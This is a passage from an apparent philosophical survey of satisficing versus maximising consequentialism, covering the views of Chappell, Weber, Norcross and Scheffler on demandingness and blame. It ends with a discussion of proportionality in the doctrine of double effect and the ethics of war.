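Pummer's own solution rejects the step from the premises to the conclusion. He imagines two buttons. The first saves a hundred children, and the second saves the same hundred and also prevents another child from losing a foot. Pressing either will drop you into a pit of red-hot coals. You may refuse to press either, and it is wrong to press the first when the second is just as easy. But it would be absurd to tell someone who won't press the second button that he ought to let the hundred children die. He has a conditional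 permission to press the first button, given that he won't press the second.

This is a convincing reply to the puzzle. It does mean that a wrong act can have a much better outcome than a permissible one, which may trouble a consequentialist. But Chappell's theory already had that feature, since it permits D and forbids C.

### Slater's objections

In 2020 Slater argued that Chappell's second clause is too harsh on people who are generous in a slightly inefficient way. Suppose you take your mother out to dinner, though you don't have to, and choose your favourite restaurant instead of hers. If she would have enjoyed hers a little more than you enjoy yours, and the effort is the same, the clause implies that you have acted wrongly.

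Weber illustrates the objection with a donor who gives all her savings to charity, which is far more than duty requires. One charity fights hunger. Another, which does slightly less good, funds research on a disease that her mother spent her career trying to cure. It seems wrong to condemn the donor for choosing the second. The Oxford blog Practical Ethics is stricter, arguing that being free to decide whether to give does not make a person free to decide where. Preferring the less effective charity is no excuse unless going against that preference would be a real sacrifice for the donor. This is persuasive if one charity saves a hundred people for every one the other saves, but less so if they do almost equal good.

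Chappell could say that the donor's attachment makes it a little harder for her to give to the hunger charity, so the second clause does not apply. But then a rescuer would also be allowed to save two people from a burning building and leave a third because he dislikes that person. Chappell must either count small differences in effort, which excuses the rescuer, or ignore them, which condemns the donor.

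Slater thinks a defender could accept this objection by treating the donor's choice as a minor wrong. His 2023 objection is more damaging. He changes Horton's case so that saving the second child means catching the child's cold as well as losing your arms. Saving both children is now very slightly harder than saving one, and Chappell's second clause covers only alternatives that take no more effort. The view therefore permits you to save one child and leave the other to die to avoid a cold.

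The same change makes murder permissible again in Mulgan's trolley case. In Weber's version, your leg is caught in a bear trap and you can free yourself only by losing it. You could then hobble to a nearby bridge and push a man onto the track, or hobble slightly further and push a sandbag. Either would stop the trolley. If the extra distance makes using the sandbag a little more burdensome, and losing a leg is already more than morality can demand, you may do nothing, push the sandbag, or push the man.

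Raising the limit until it covers the walk to the sandbag would forbid pushing the man, but it would also require you to sacrifice your leg. If that seems acceptable, one can make the sacrifice worse until it no longer does. Chappell himself says that it is never permissible to do just a little good when slightly more effort would do a huge amount. He hoped to guarantee this by letting the limit vary with the situation, but a limit that permits you to do nothing cannot also require you to walk the extra distance.

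### Slater's attempts at repair

Slater considers several ways to save the theory. One is to require an agent who exceeds the limit to do the most good she can at roughly the same level of effort. Suppose a donor feels that giving any sum from £50 to £99 takes about the same effort, but that giving £100 is noticeably harder. A gift of £50 saves one child, every extra penny does slightly more good, and £100 saves two children. The rule requires a donor who would have given £50 to give £99, but it doesn't require her to give the extra pound that would save a second child.

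One could make her check again from £99, where £100 no longer looks so different. She would then have to give £100 and check again, and so on as long as giving more did more good. Slater points out that extreme demands arise this way in ordinary life. Each further gift is only slightly harder than the last, but together they may take everything she has.

A milder rule would forbid an agent only from passing up an option that takes similar effort and does significantly more good. If "significantly" means by a large proportion, killing Bob may be forbidden when there are ten people on the trolley but permitted when there are a thousand. If it means by a fixed amount, such as one life, a donor who has already given generously must keep giving as long as a few more dollars would save someone else, while a person who does only the minimum has no such duty.

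A better repair is to divide the additional good by the additional effort, and to require the harder act if the result is high enough. This rule forbids saving only one child to avoid a cold, and it may allow the donor to support her mother's cause. Slater finds it promising but thinks it fails for people with unusual motives. Suppose an agent can reach either a gun or a sandbag, and would lose her legs on the way to either. She hates Bob so much that going to the sandbag takes far more willpower than getting the gun and shooting him. Dividing the extra good by this large extra effort gives a low result, so the rule permits her to kill Bob.

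One could measure the effort by what a typical person, who does not long to shoot Bob, would need. Slater objects that this abandons Chappell's reason for caring about willpower, which was that the burden falls on the actual agent's will. But Chappell already treats malicious desires as a sign of inadequate concern, and raises the limit to cover the effort of resisting them. Something similar might work here, but the limit would then have to be high enough to require her to give up her legs, although people without such hatred could keep theirs.

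### Weber's ratio

Weber thinks these problems come from setting any fixed limit on burdens. He argues that a moral requirement can be excessive even when the burden is small. For example, you could take a spare bouquet to an elderly neighbour, who would enjoy it a little, but the weather is bad and your chair is comfortable. The effort is well below any reasonable limit, yet nobody would blame you for staying in.

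Morality can also require a very great sacrifice. Suppose you are stuck on a railway track in front of a full express train, and can save yourself only by blowing the train up. Refraining will cost you your life, but you must still refrain. Weber concludes that what matters is how the burden compares with the good it achieves. On his view, which he calls ratio satisficing utilitarianism, an act is permissible exactly when

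1. no alternative that is equally or less burdensome has a better outcome, and
2. no alternative that is more burdensome and has a better outcome achieves a sufficient ratio of extra good to extra burden.

For a more burdensome act a and a less burdensome act b, the ratio is

(goodness of a − goodness of b) / (burden of a − burden of b)

In Slater's version of Horton's case, suppose that each child's life is worth 100 units, your arms 40 and the cold 1, and that a ratio of 4 is sufficient. The net values below already include your own loss.

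| Act | Net value | Burden | Ratio compared with doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | – |
| Save one child | 60 | 40 | 1.5 |
| Save both | 159 | 41 | about 3.9 |

Compared with doing nothing, neither rescue has a ratio of good to burden as high as 4, so you may do nothing. But saving both instead of one adds 99 units of good for one unit of burden, a ratio of 99, so it is wrong to save only one. If there were a third child in the building and saving that child added no burden, the ratio for saving all three would be about 6.3, and you would have to give up your arms.

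Weber's view also lets the donor choose the research charity, but only if her attachment to her mother's work is strong enough in proportion to the good she forgoes. Suppose the hunger charity would do 10 units more good, but giving to it would be 5 units more burdensome because of that attachment. The ratio of extra good to extra burden is 2, so she may choose either. If supporting the hunger charity were only 1 unit more burdensome, the ratio would be 10 and she would have to support it. When two acts are equally burdensome, Weber's first condition requires the better one even if the difference is trivial, though he lets readers who dislike this weaken the condition.

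Weber's rule faces a related problem with the bouquet. If taking your neighbour the flowers does 2 units of good for 1 unit of burden, the ratio is 2 and you don't have to take them. But if she is in the next room and the burden is a tenth of a unit, the ratio is 20 and you must. Weber argued that blame is too serious a response to such a trivial failure. The good at stake is just as trivial when the neighbour is nearer, so his argument seems to count against his own rule here.

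### How high the ratio should be

Weber defends a constant ratio of good to burden against the philosopher Ulla Wessels, who would require more good for each unit of burden as a person's total burden grows. Suppose every €50 you donate saves one life. With a constant ratio, if the first €50 is worth the burden, the same reasoning seems to apply to every later €50, until you have nothing left.

One could build this into Weber's formula by replacing each burden x with an exponential function of it, such as 2 to the power x. An increase in burden from 1 to 2 would then count as 2 units, and an increase from 9 to 10 as 512. Weber thinks this is unnecessary, because losing €50 hurts more when you have less money. Later gifts are therefore already more burdensome, and their ratio falls even though the standard stays the same. Similarly, he argues that if the twenty-first hour of hard work takes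 more willpower than the first, its burden is already greater. If it doesn't, he sees no reason to treat that hour differently.

Weber also denies that his threshold causes the same trouble at the borderline as other thresholds. His ratio changes with any change in the good or the burden, whereas Chappell's limit stays the same however much good the agent could do by going just beyond it. A tiny change in an act's value can still make it obligatory, but that is true for optimisers too.

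Weber does not say what the ratio should be, and the choice matters a great deal. Suppose we measure burdens by loss of welfare, and saving a stranger gives her fifty more good years. With a ratio of 4, you must give up as much as ten years' worth of your own well-being to save her, since that leaves a net gain of forty. With a ratio of 1,000, you could let her die to avoid losing the equivalent of nineteen days. Since a small gift can save a life, even this lenient ratio would require well-off people to keep giving until the loss of another $100 was a serious hardship. Weber's theory improves on fixed limits, but it will not satisfy people who think they have only a modest duty to give to strangers.

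Nor does he answer Slater's case of the woman who hates Bob. He mentions Slater's version of the ratio only to point out that it still includes a fixed limit on effort. His own version has no such limit, but its verdict is worse, because it requires her to help and permits her to do so by murdering Bob. Suppose there are ten people on the trolley, losing her legs is a burden of 40, and her hatred makes the route to the sandbag a burden of 70. Shooting Bob has a net value of 860, and using the sandbag 930. The sandbag adds 70 units of good for 30 units of burden, a ratio of about 2.3, which is too low to require the sandbag, so she may shoot him. But the ratio of shooting Bob compared with doing nothing is 21.5, which is high enough that she may not do nothing.

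### Case's doubt

Chappell and Weber both assume that a theory becomes less demanding if it requires less, but Case disputes this. He compares a theory that makes harsh requirements with a harsh, useless law that nobody enforces. Such a law requires burdensome acts but gives people no reason to do them. Case concludes that a theory is demanding only if it implies that people have most reason, all things considered, to make large sacrifices.

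Satisficing may be just as demanding as optimising if we judge a theory's demands by what it says an agent has most reason to do. Suppose Sally can buy her friend Susan either of two presents at the same price, and one would give Susan 25 more units of pleasure than the other. A satisficer might say that Sally need not buy any present at all, but will agree with the optimiser that the more pleasing one is better by 25 units. A satisficer may also tell a man who wants new shoes that he has no duty to give away his $100 to save a life. But the satisficer may still think that the man has most reason to save the life, and so to make the sacrifice.

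One could reply that duties matter because people deserve blame for failing in them. Case imagines two theories that agree about how much reason Sam has to perform some act, but only the first says he deserves blame for not doing it. Case finds it unclear that the first theory is more demanding. If blame is a burden that Sam has reason to avoid, then the theories do not agree about his reasons.

Case's argument applies directly to Chappell and Weber, since both use satisficing only to settle what people can be blamed for and keep the optimiser's account of what they have most reason to do. Weber takes the demandingness objection to be about blame. He can therefore agree with the man with the shoes that others would be wrong to condemn him, but not that he has no good reason to live like a refugee, because on the optimiser's account he does have such a reason.

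### Scheffler's prerogative

Scheffler (1982), in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, offers a rival view that does address the man's reasons. He keeps the consequentialist's impartial ranking of outcomes and agrees that people may always do what is best. But he adds an agent-centred prerogative, a permission to give one's own interests more weight than other people's. An agent who uses it may choose a lesser outcome unless some better outcome exceeds it by more than a certain multiple of what she would have to sacrifice.

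With a multiple of 4, this gives the same answers as Weber's rule in the case of the two children. Saving both is 159 units better than doing nothing and requires a sacrifice of 41. Since 159 is less than 4 × 41 = 164, you may do nothing. Saving both is 99 units better than saving one and requires only one more unit of sacrifice, so you may not save only one. *A Non-proportional Hybrid Moral Theory* (1997) objects to using a constant proportion and replaces it with a prerogative in which the weight of the agent's sacrifice varies.

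Weber acknowledges that the two theories have the same structure, but they justify it differently. Scheffler thinks that each person's own point of view matters independently of the impartial one. Weber objects that utilitarians cannot accept this without giving up their account of what people have most reason to do, and that it forces Scheffler to measure burdens by welfare. The first point is an advantage if Case is right, because a theory that changes people's reasons really does become less demanding.

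Any such theory must pass a test that Kagan (1984), in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?*, sets for defenders of ordinary morality. They must explain why people may refuse some sacrifices but not others, and why it is admirable to make a sacrifice one may refuse. Thomas Nagel held that a person's own projects can give her reasons that outweigh the general good. Kagan replies that it would then be hard to see why she may sacrifice those projects, since she would be acting against the stronger reasons. Scheffler avoids this problem because he permits but does not require an agent to give her own interests extra weight, so she may still choose to make the sacrifice.

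Because Scheffler does not combine the prerogative with any rule against harming people, it can also permit killing for one's own benefit. Suppose you can keep your arms only by killing a stranger. Sparing the stranger has the better outcome by 100 − 40 = 60 units, but this is less than four times your sacrifice of 40, so under the prerogative you may kill him. Kagan and others objected to the prerogative on these grounds, and Scheffler later modified it in reply.

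Weber's theory permits the same killing, and another that he treats as wrong. He describes two people who both need a lifesaving drug that belongs to one of them, and he notes that common-sense morality forbids the other to kill for it, even to save his own life. But if one will live and the other will die either way, and nothing else is at stake, neither outcome is better. Weber's rule therefore permits the man without the drug to kill the man who has it. An optimiser must also permit this killing, because no available option is better.

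## The defence of maximising, and rightness by degrees

Satisficers find it hard to excuse a lesser outcome without also excusing pointless loss, and this difficulty indirectly supports requiring the best. Optimisers also have a direct argument. It resembles Pettit's argument about rational choice, but its conclusion is that choosing the lesser option is wrong, not merely irrational.

### From "most reason" to "required"

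Vallentyne (2006), in *Against Maximizing Act-Consequentialism*, sets out the argument in a form he finds in Kagan's work. If we ignore constraints such as a ban on killing, it runs as follows:

1. An act is permissible only if moral reasons support it at least as strongly as they support any alternative.
2. The value of an act's consequences is always a moral reason for performing it.
3. There are no other moral reasons.
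4. So an act is permissible only if no alternative has better consequences.

Consequentialists can hardly object to the two claims about value. In the running example, the options are worth 100 (A), 85 (B), 60 (C), 5 (D), 0 (doing nothing) and −10 (E). The two claims imply that the agent has most reason to choose A, but not that she acts wrongly if she chooses B. That conclusion also needs the opening premise, that she is required to do what she has most reason to do, which satisficers deny.

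Vallentyne has a reason to wrap his wife's birthday present carefully, because it will make her happier, but he does nothing wrong if he wraps it badly. He calls a reason insistent if it helps to determine whether an act is permissible, and non-insistent if it only makes the act more desirable. Only insistent reasons affect permissibility, so the argument assumes that every improvement in the outcome, however small, gives the agent one. A satisficer can reply that extra value stops giving her insistent reasons once the outcome is good enough. She can also say that a permissible act needs only adequate support from insistent reasons, not the best support.

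An optimiser might say that "right" simply means "supported by the strongest moral reasons". Norcross objects that anyone who believes in supererogatory acts would then be confused about the meaning of a word, which is very hard to believe. Kagan replied that an optimiser can present the claim as a substantive truth about morality, and Norcross (2025), in *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance*, agrees that this is possible. The claim then needs support, and Kagan suggested that an act is required when the reasons for it are decisive, meaning that they settle what a person who conformed perfectly to morality would do. Such a person would presumably choose A. A satisficer can accept that and still deny that everyone who falls short of perfection acts wrongly.

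Optimisers also draw the line between right and wrong in a strange place. Chappell, in *Deontic Pluralism and the Right Amount of Good*, quotes the philosopher Peter Railton's complaint that it falls "infinitesimally below the very best action possible". Chappell imagines somebody getting worked up over a lost penny in Utopia. He also compares the optimising rule with its mirror image, which says that only the very worst option is wrong. That rule is sillier, but both attach all the significance to one end of a scale with many degrees.

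### Wrong but not blameworthy

Optimisers can answer that B sounds permissible only because people hear "wrong" as an accusation. Mill encouraged this when he wrote that we call an act wrong only if we think the person ought to be punished for it, even if only by his own conscience. Sidgwick separated wrongness from blame. In a passage Norcross quotes, he said that a utilitarian who hands out praise must consider "not the usefulness of the quality, but the usefulness of the praise"; the same reasoning applies to blame.

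Suppose a woman gives 10% of her income to famine relief, while people like her usually give 2%, and she could do the most good by giving 40%. She acts wrongly by the optimiser's criterion. But she may stop giving if her friends criticise her, and others may follow her example if she is praised, so an optimiser should praise her. In their summary of *The Point of View of the Universe*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer defend this as a sound reply to the demandingness objection and connect it with what the philosopher Derek Parfit called "blameless wrongdoing".

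The distinction between the criterion and everyday rules also helps defend the woman. If a public rule of giving 10% would raise more money than a stricter one, she is following the best available rule even though she falls short of the criterion.

Hooker (2016), in *Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules*, thinks that this concedes too much. He argues that if nobody should blame people for following the best public rules, there are strong reasons to let those rules determine what is wrong. De Lazari-Radek and Singer disagree, following Sidgwick in holding that it can be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly. Breaking a promise might be an example if nobody discovers it, because it could do some good without weakening anyone's trust in promises, while a public rule that allowed such breaches would weaken that trust.

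Some optimisers reject outright the intuition behind the objection. Norcross considers it respectable to insist that morality is very demanding, and points out that common sense once gave women a lower moral status than men. He also suspects that intuitions against demanding moralities serve the interests of influential people. This is a fair reply to the man who would rather have new shoes than save a life, but it does not help with the lost penny, where nobody's interests could be distorting our judgement.

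If wrongness is separate from blame, the man with the shoes may act wrongly even though nobody should reproach him and his feeling guilty would do no good. It is then unclear what "wrong" adds to "he could have done better". Chappell presses this point, and notes that de Lazari-Radek and Singer treat "What ought I to do?" as equivalent to "What do I have most reason to do?" If that is all the optimiser means, "required" follows from "most reason" almost by definition. But then she no longer disagrees with a satisficer who says that the man has most reason to give the money away but may keep it.

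### Vallentyne on moral freedom

Freeing people from blame does not give them a choice among permissible acts. Vallentyne objects that, apart from occasional ties, optimising permits people only one act at a time. Common sense permits a fairly wide range, which leaves people room to decide how to live.

He distinguishes this from the demandingness objection with two illustrative theories. An egoist who must always do what is best for himself never has to make an excessive sacrifice, but he almost never has more than one permissible option. Under "satisficing anti-egoism", the permissible acts are those whose outcomes are among the worst 30% for the agent. An agent who follows this theory has many options, but he must make sacrifices that ruin his life.

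The freedom objection applies only if the optimiser's ranking is fine-grained and nearly complete. Suppose the optimiser ranks outcomes only as good, neutral or bad, and "good" means at least 50 units better than doing nothing. Then A, B and C tie for best, and the agent may choose any of them. A satisficer with a threshold of 50 permits the same three acts, but can say that A is better than C. This optimiser has to call them equally good, even if the 40 units between them are 40 lives. An optimiser could instead treat two outcomes as incomparable whenever each is better for somebody. That would permit far more acts, but this ranking is just as worrying, because a great benefit to thousands would not make an outcome better if it slightly inconvenienced one person.

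An optimiser with an ordinary ranking can count the value of living one's own life as part of the outcome. She can also support a social practice of leaving people alone, since, as Chappell says, forcing everyone to act as well as possible would probably backfire. This does not satisfy Vallentyne, who thinks people are morally permitted to do less than the best.

His objection is strongest for choices that shape a life, such as whom to spend time with or what work to do. It is weak in the case of Achilles, who could lift everyone out of poverty by entering a larger number on a keypad, because nobody needs the freedom to enter a smaller one. Vallentyne concludes that a plausible theory with an impartial ranking must satisfice, but leaves open how. One of his suggestions is to permit any option at least as valuable as 80% of those available. In the running example, this permits A and B. If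 the agent gains ten more ways of doing the harm that E does, D is at least as good as 13 of the 16 options, or 81%, so adding harmful options makes D permissible too.

### Norcross's case against any line

On Norcross's scalar consequentialism, A is 15 units better than B, so the agent has that much more moral reason to choose A, but there is no further fundamental fact that A is required or that B is wrong. Because the theory makes no demands, it avoids the objection that consequentialism is too demanding.

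Norcross's main argument concerns small differences around the threshold for doing one's duty. Suppose Smith and Jones have the same income, and each has a duty to give at least 10% of it to charity. Smith is wavering between 9% and 10%, and Jones between 11% and 12%. Either increase would provide another $5,000, but you have time to persuade only one of them. Smith will do his duty only if you persuade him, while Jones will do his whatever you say. Norcross thinks a utilitarian should not care which one is persuaded, because the money does the same good.

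If crossing the line between wrong and right mattered in itself, it should be worth some loss of money. Suppose each man's duty is to give $10,000. You can persuade Smith to give $10,000 instead of $9,000, or Jones to give $9,000 instead of $7,999. Only Smith would cross the line, but persuading Jones would raise one dollar more. Norcross says no utilitarian would think it more important to persuade Smith.

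The same reasoning threatens the line at zero on which the net-good standard depends. Norcross imagines two gods who will each toss a coin unless you talk them out of it. Bart will create a world worth either +1 or −1, and Lisa a world worth either +1 or a billion. Persuading Bart would ensure that his world contains more good than bad, but talking to Lisa is obviously more important. Zero is a less arbitrary line than 50, but that does not make crossing it especially valuable.

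McElwee (2022), in *Right and Wrong*, reports Gerald Lang's reply that Norcross's argument proves too much. Suppose you can raise Smith's gift from 9% to 10%, or Jones's from 10% to 11%. You should not care whether Jones's gift ends up better than Smith's or merely as good. By Norcross's reasoning, facts about which acts are better would then be unimportant too, but he wants to keep those facts. This reply seems weaker than Norcross's argument, because he can say that he compares each person's act with that person's own alternatives, not with what somebody else does.

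Kagan objected that the line between right and wrong need not matter to bystanders, since it is Smith who should care whether he acts rightly. Norcross answers with the example of a utilitarian who wakes up with a hangover. She faced two decisions yesterday and remembers that a friend talked her into the better of two options in one of them, but she can't remember which decision it was. In one decision, the better option was the best available and would have added 10 units of pleasure. In the other, it was only the second best available but would have added 11. Norcross thinks the utilitarian should hope that her friend persuaded her in the second decision, although she would then have acted wrongly both times.

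That is convincing about what a utilitarian should hope for, but it does not show that no act is wrong. Chappell points out that a property can be real without making the world better or worse, and deserving blame may be such a property.

Norcross also argues that any line is arbitrary, including the optimiser's. We treat first place in a race as very different from second, but we could as easily honour the top three runners equally. The philosopher Rob Lawlor uses sport to make the opposite point. Long jumps vary in length by degrees, but a jumper either wins the competition or doesn't. The example shows that an all-or-nothing property can depend on one that comes in degrees. Norcross can still reply that the importance of winning is a convention.

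McElwee gives a better answer on behalf of satisficers. A moderately affluent person who gives half his income clearly does enough, and one who gives a pittance clearly does not. The line between them may be blurred, like the line between bald and not bald, but it need not be arbitrary. He adds that satisficers already accept most of what makes the scalar view attractive. They need to rank acts before they can draw a line across the ranking, and they can agree that some wrong acts are much worse than others.

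### Guidance, and the word "must"

Critics often object that a theory without duties cannot guide anyone. Norcross replies that if one act is better than another, that is already a reason to prefer it. Someone who thinks cauliflower is better for her than pizza has guidance about what to eat for dinner, and stronger guidance if she thinks it is much better.

McElwee agrees, and thinks a ranking can be more useful than a single instruction. A consumer magazine that named only the best car would not help a reader who could not afford it and needed to know the next best. Likewise, the man who will not give away $100 can learn from a ranking that giving $50 is much better than giving nothing.

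According to McElwee, a ranking of acts lacks the force of "must". Someone who walks past a drowning child has chosen an option far down the list, but other people would also be right to feel angry with him, and he ought to feel guilty. McElwee thinks a complete moral theory has to include an account of when such feelings are warranted, which a bare ranking does not provide.

Norcross makes room for these judgements in two ways. First, he allows that it may be useful for a society to speak of right and wrong and to blame people. Norcross (2020) observes in *Morality by degrees* that many people find simple commands easier to follow than reasons of varying strength. Second, he suggests that consequentialists could count callousness, or a desire to make others suffer, as deserving blame, and use "wrong" as a useful label for the acts that typically come from such traits, without treating wrongness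 as a fundamental fact.

Norcross's other proposal is that, in a given conversation, "right" means at least as good as some option that the speakers treat as the appropriate standard. "Tall" works similarly, since a man of six feet three inches is tall for a Canadian but perhaps not for a professional basketball player. In one example, two admirers of the novelist Ayn Rand are discussing her work beside a pond while children drown in it. Norcross accepts the startling consequence that, if their shared standard is low enough, one of them may speak truly when he tells the other that it is permissible to go on talking.

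Norcross adds that it would have been much better to save the children, whatever anyone's standard, and better still if the two had been inclined to call their own inaction wrong. But on this view, a passer-by who shouts that they are acting wrongly would not be contradicting them, because she would be applying a different standard of wrongness. Most people would think that the man by the pond had said something false, which is a considerable objection to doing without a line between right and wrong.

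### Chappell's three answers

Chappell keeps the scalar ranking and adds two thresholds to it, one for each of two senses of "ought". He calls this view deontic pluralism. In the first sense, people ought to do what they have most reason to do, and the optimiser describes this correctly. In the second, they ought to do whatever decent concern for others requires, and they deserve blame if they don't. He thinks the satisficer is right about this second sense, provided that she adopts a limit like his on how much willpower morality can demand.

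With that limit set at 3 units, as before, the running example has these answers:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What does the agent have most reason to do? | Choose A |
| Which acts are compatible with adequate concern for others? | A, B and D |
| How much better is B than D? | 80 units |

An optimiser who says that the agent ought to choose A does not disagree with a satisficer who says that she may choose D. Both can accept the scalar consequentialist's claim that B is far better than D. Chappell thinks each standard has a use. People can aspire to do what is best and still need a firm minimum for the many occasions when they fall short. We also hold strangers to the minimum, but rarely think it our business to ask exactly how much they gave to charity.

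This depends on a distinction between useful blame and warranted blame, which Sidgwick's account of praise does not provide. Norcross imagines that Agnes has always done as much good as she could, but that punishing her as a scapegoat would do slightly more good than sparing her. It would be absurd to infer that she had acted wrongly. Norcross takes this as a reason to deny that utilitarians can define wrongness by blame. Chappell and McElwee reply that blame is a feeling as well as an act. It may be useful to express blame towards Agnes, just as it may be useful to show fear of something harmless, but the feeling would not fit what she has done. Norcross distrusts judgements about which feelings are fitting, because religions, rulers and corporations have influenced them so much.

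Chappell also uses warranted blame to explain why killing seems worse than letting die, which is a difficulty for every version of satisficing that judges acts by their outcomes. A killer is usually vividly aware of his victim, while people who give nothing to charity seldom think about the strangers who will die. Someone who ignores a need right in front of him shows less concern for others than someone who ignores one he hardly notices. So the killer usually deserves more blame, even if the same number of people die. The explanation also fits most people's view that leaving a drowning child to die is almost as bad as killing the child.

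Salience cannot explain our judgement of every killing, however. A factory owner might save money by dumping waste that he knows will kill someone in a distant country, and never think of that person again. His victim is no more vivid to him than the people whom charities could save, yet most of us would blame him more than a man who merely fails to donate.

### One dispute or two

Chappell's distinction leaves little to argue about in the case of the shoes, since the optimiser is talking about the man's reasons and the satisficer about blame. An optimiser could still insist that the man acts wrongly in some third sense that nobody can define. Parfit believed in such a sense, which he expressed as "mustn't-be-done". Chappell thinks it fits consequentialism badly, because we would expect bystanders to take special care to prevent acts that mustn't be done, and the case of Smith and Jones suggests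 that consequentialists have no reason to.

Other disagreements remain, each about one of the two questions. Slote denies that a moderate person always has most reason to take the better option, because he counts her not needing more as a reason against it. Sidgwick and Chappell would disagree about blame. If reproaching people who give 10% would raise a great deal of money, then by Sidgwick's principle we should reproach them, and there is no further question of whether they deserve it. Chappell could agree that the reproach is useful and still think it undeserved.

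Some satisficers fare worse than others under this division. Achilles had most reason to enter the full number, and he is also to blame for not doing so, because it would have been just as easy.

Chappell's compromise also gives Vallentyne less than he asked for, because it limits what people can be blamed for but not what they have most reason to do. If a person believes that she is permitted to spend her free evening as she likes, and not just that others should not blame her for it, Chappell's theory does not give her that permission.

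## Proportionality in the doctrine of double effect

Taken alone, the net-good standard allows someone to kill one person to save two. The doctrine of double effect includes a similar test, but only as one of several conditions, and the others rule out many such acts.

Under the doctrine of double effect, a person may sometimes cause harm as a foreseen but unintended side effect of a good result, even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that result (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Doctrine of Double Effect*). A standard illustration compares two bomber pilots. The tactical bomber attacks a military target and foresees that civilians nearby will die. The terror bomber kills the same number of civilians on purpose, to weaken the enemy's resolve. Defenders of the doctrine think that only the tactical bomber can be acting permissibly. Someone who judges acts purely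 by their outcomes cannot distinguish the two, since the same number of people die.

### The four conditions

Mangan (1949), in *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect*, gave one of the standard statements. A person may perform an act that she expects to have both a good and a bad effect, provided that

- the act itself is good or at least morally neutral,
- she intends the good effect and not the bad one,
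- the bad effect is not the means by which she produces the good one, and
- there is a "proportionately grave reason" for permitting the bad effect.

The terror bomber intends civilian deaths as a means, so he violates the conditions on intention and means. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a doctor gives a patient a lethal dose of morphine to relieve the pain of kidney stones. She intends only that relief, and the patient's death is not a means to it, so only the proportionality condition explains why she acts wrongly.

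Roughley, in *The Double Failure of 'Double Effect'*, calls this last condition uncontroversial. Few people would deny that some such condition is needed, but there are several views of what makes a reason proportionate, and they lead to different conclusions in ordinary cases.

### From Aquinas to the present

The doctrine of double effect is usually credited to the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas, who was discussing self-defence. He observed that one act can have two effects, such as saving the defender's life and killing the attacker, and he allowed such an act if the defender intends only to save himself. But he added that a defender who uses more violence than he needs acts wrongly. If a shove would stop the attacker as surely as a sword, the defender may not use the sword, even if his life is important enough to justify a killing. On whose life counts for more, Aquinas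 said only that a man has a stricter duty to protect his own life than another's.

Later authors paid more attention to weighing the two effects. According to Mangan, Cardinal Cajetan argued in the early sixteenth century that defending one's life was proportionate to the attacker's death, and that even defending one's property could be, if there was no other way to keep or recover it. In 1647 a theologian of the Salamanca school known as the Salmanticenses treated the subject more generally. He required a stronger reason for acting when the evil was greater, more certain to follow or more closely connected with the act, and when there would be fewer ways to prevent it afterwards.

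The Jesuit Jean-Pierre Gury set out all four conditions in a widely used manual of 1850. He explained the demand for a "proportionately serious reason" by saying that we must prevent harm to our neighbour when we can do so without a proportionately serious loss to ourselves. On this explanation, an agent who could avoid the harm without losing anything has no proportionate reason to cause it, however much good her act does.

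Kaczor (1998) argues in *Double-Effect Reasoning* that the doctrine changed in character between Aquinas and the manuals. He sees proportionalism, a later movement in Catholic ethics that made proportionate reason central to judging acts, as an extension of the manuals rather than a return to Aquinas.

More recent statements differ in whether they mention alternatives. The *New Catholic Encyclopedia* requires the good effect to be desirable enough to compensate for the bad one. It deals with alternatives under the condition on intention, where it adds that an agent who could attain the good effect without the bad one should do so. Read literally, this applies only when she could avoid the harm altogether, so it does not require her to choose the less harmful of two harmful methods. In 2022 Peter Cataldo listed five factors that the Catholic tradition uses to judge proportionality, including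 how bad the effect is and how certain it is to occur, but not whether a less harmful method was available. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* suggests a separate condition requiring agents to try to minimise the harm they foresee and consider less harmful alternatives.

### Three readings of "proportionate"

These formulations leave room for three readings of the proportionality condition:

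- On the net-good reading, the good must exceed the harm.
- On the margin reading, the good must exceed the harm by a sufficient amount.
- On the least-harm reading, there must be no less harmful way to achieve the same good.

The net-good reading is close to the formula in Bentham's original text. Hurka (2005), in *Proportionality in the Morality of War*, finds it in James Turner Johnson, who holds that the total good a war achieves must outweigh the total evil. Hurka points out that this does not require the war to have the best possible effects. On Douglas Lackey's even more permissive view, a war for a just cause is proportionate unless it does "a great deal more harm than good", so it could do somewhat more harm than good and still be proportionate.

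McMahan (2016), in *Proportionality and Necessity in Jus in Bello*, defends a version of the margin reading. If the same people suffer the harm and receive the benefit, the benefit may not need to be larger than the harm. If the benefit goes to different people, it must be substantially larger. McMahan infers from common reactions to trolley cases that most people would accept killing an innocent bystander as a side effect only if it saved at least five others.

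If proportionality requires saving at least five people for each bystander killed, it matters who counts as saved. McMahan imagines soldiers who can rescue 100 civilians by an attack that will kill 20 bystanders. Ten of the soldiers will also die unless they defend themselves in a way that kills two more bystanders. McMahan argues that these ten do not count as saved, since they are in danger only because they chose to intervene. Compared with staying at home, the soldiers save 100 people and kill 22, which is too many. Counting the ten would raise the number saved to 110, and the ratio would be exactly five to one.

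### Proportionality and necessity in war

Writers on the ethics of war usually treat the least-harm reading as a separate condition, which they call necessity. Hurka explains why both necessity and proportionality are needed. If an army can achieve a trivial military goal only by an attack that will kill thousands of civilians as a side effect, the attack satisfies necessity, but the harm is out of all proportion to the goal. Conversely, a war might achieve important goods with tolerable harm when diplomacy would have achieved the same goods peacefully. The war is proportionate, considered by itself, but unnecessary.

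Hurka adds that proportionality can include necessity if it is made comparative. The net effects of the war and of each alternative are measured against doing nothing, and the war is permissible only if its net effect is the best. In a later chapter, *Proportionality and Necessity* (2008), he describes the two conditions as independent but still explains necessity by the same comparison.

This comes close to optimising, but Hurka restricts which goods and alternatives are relevant. The money spent on the Gulf War of 1991 might have done more good as development aid to Africa, but that would not make the war unnecessary, because aid to Africa was not a way of getting Iraq out of Kuwait. Hurka also excludes some benefits of the war itself. If fighting happened to end a recession, he would deny that the economic gain could help to justify killing, although economic harm does count against a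 war.

### Three drugs

A medical example shows how far the readings differ. Suppose a doctor can give a patient any one of three equally available drugs. A single scale measures both benefits and side effects, and giving no drug has a value of zero.

| | Good | Harm | Net value | Good per unit of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug 1 | 100 | 30 | 70 | 3.3 |
| Drug 2 | 100 | 5 | 95 | 20 |
| Drug 3 | 140 | 40 | 100 | 3.5 |

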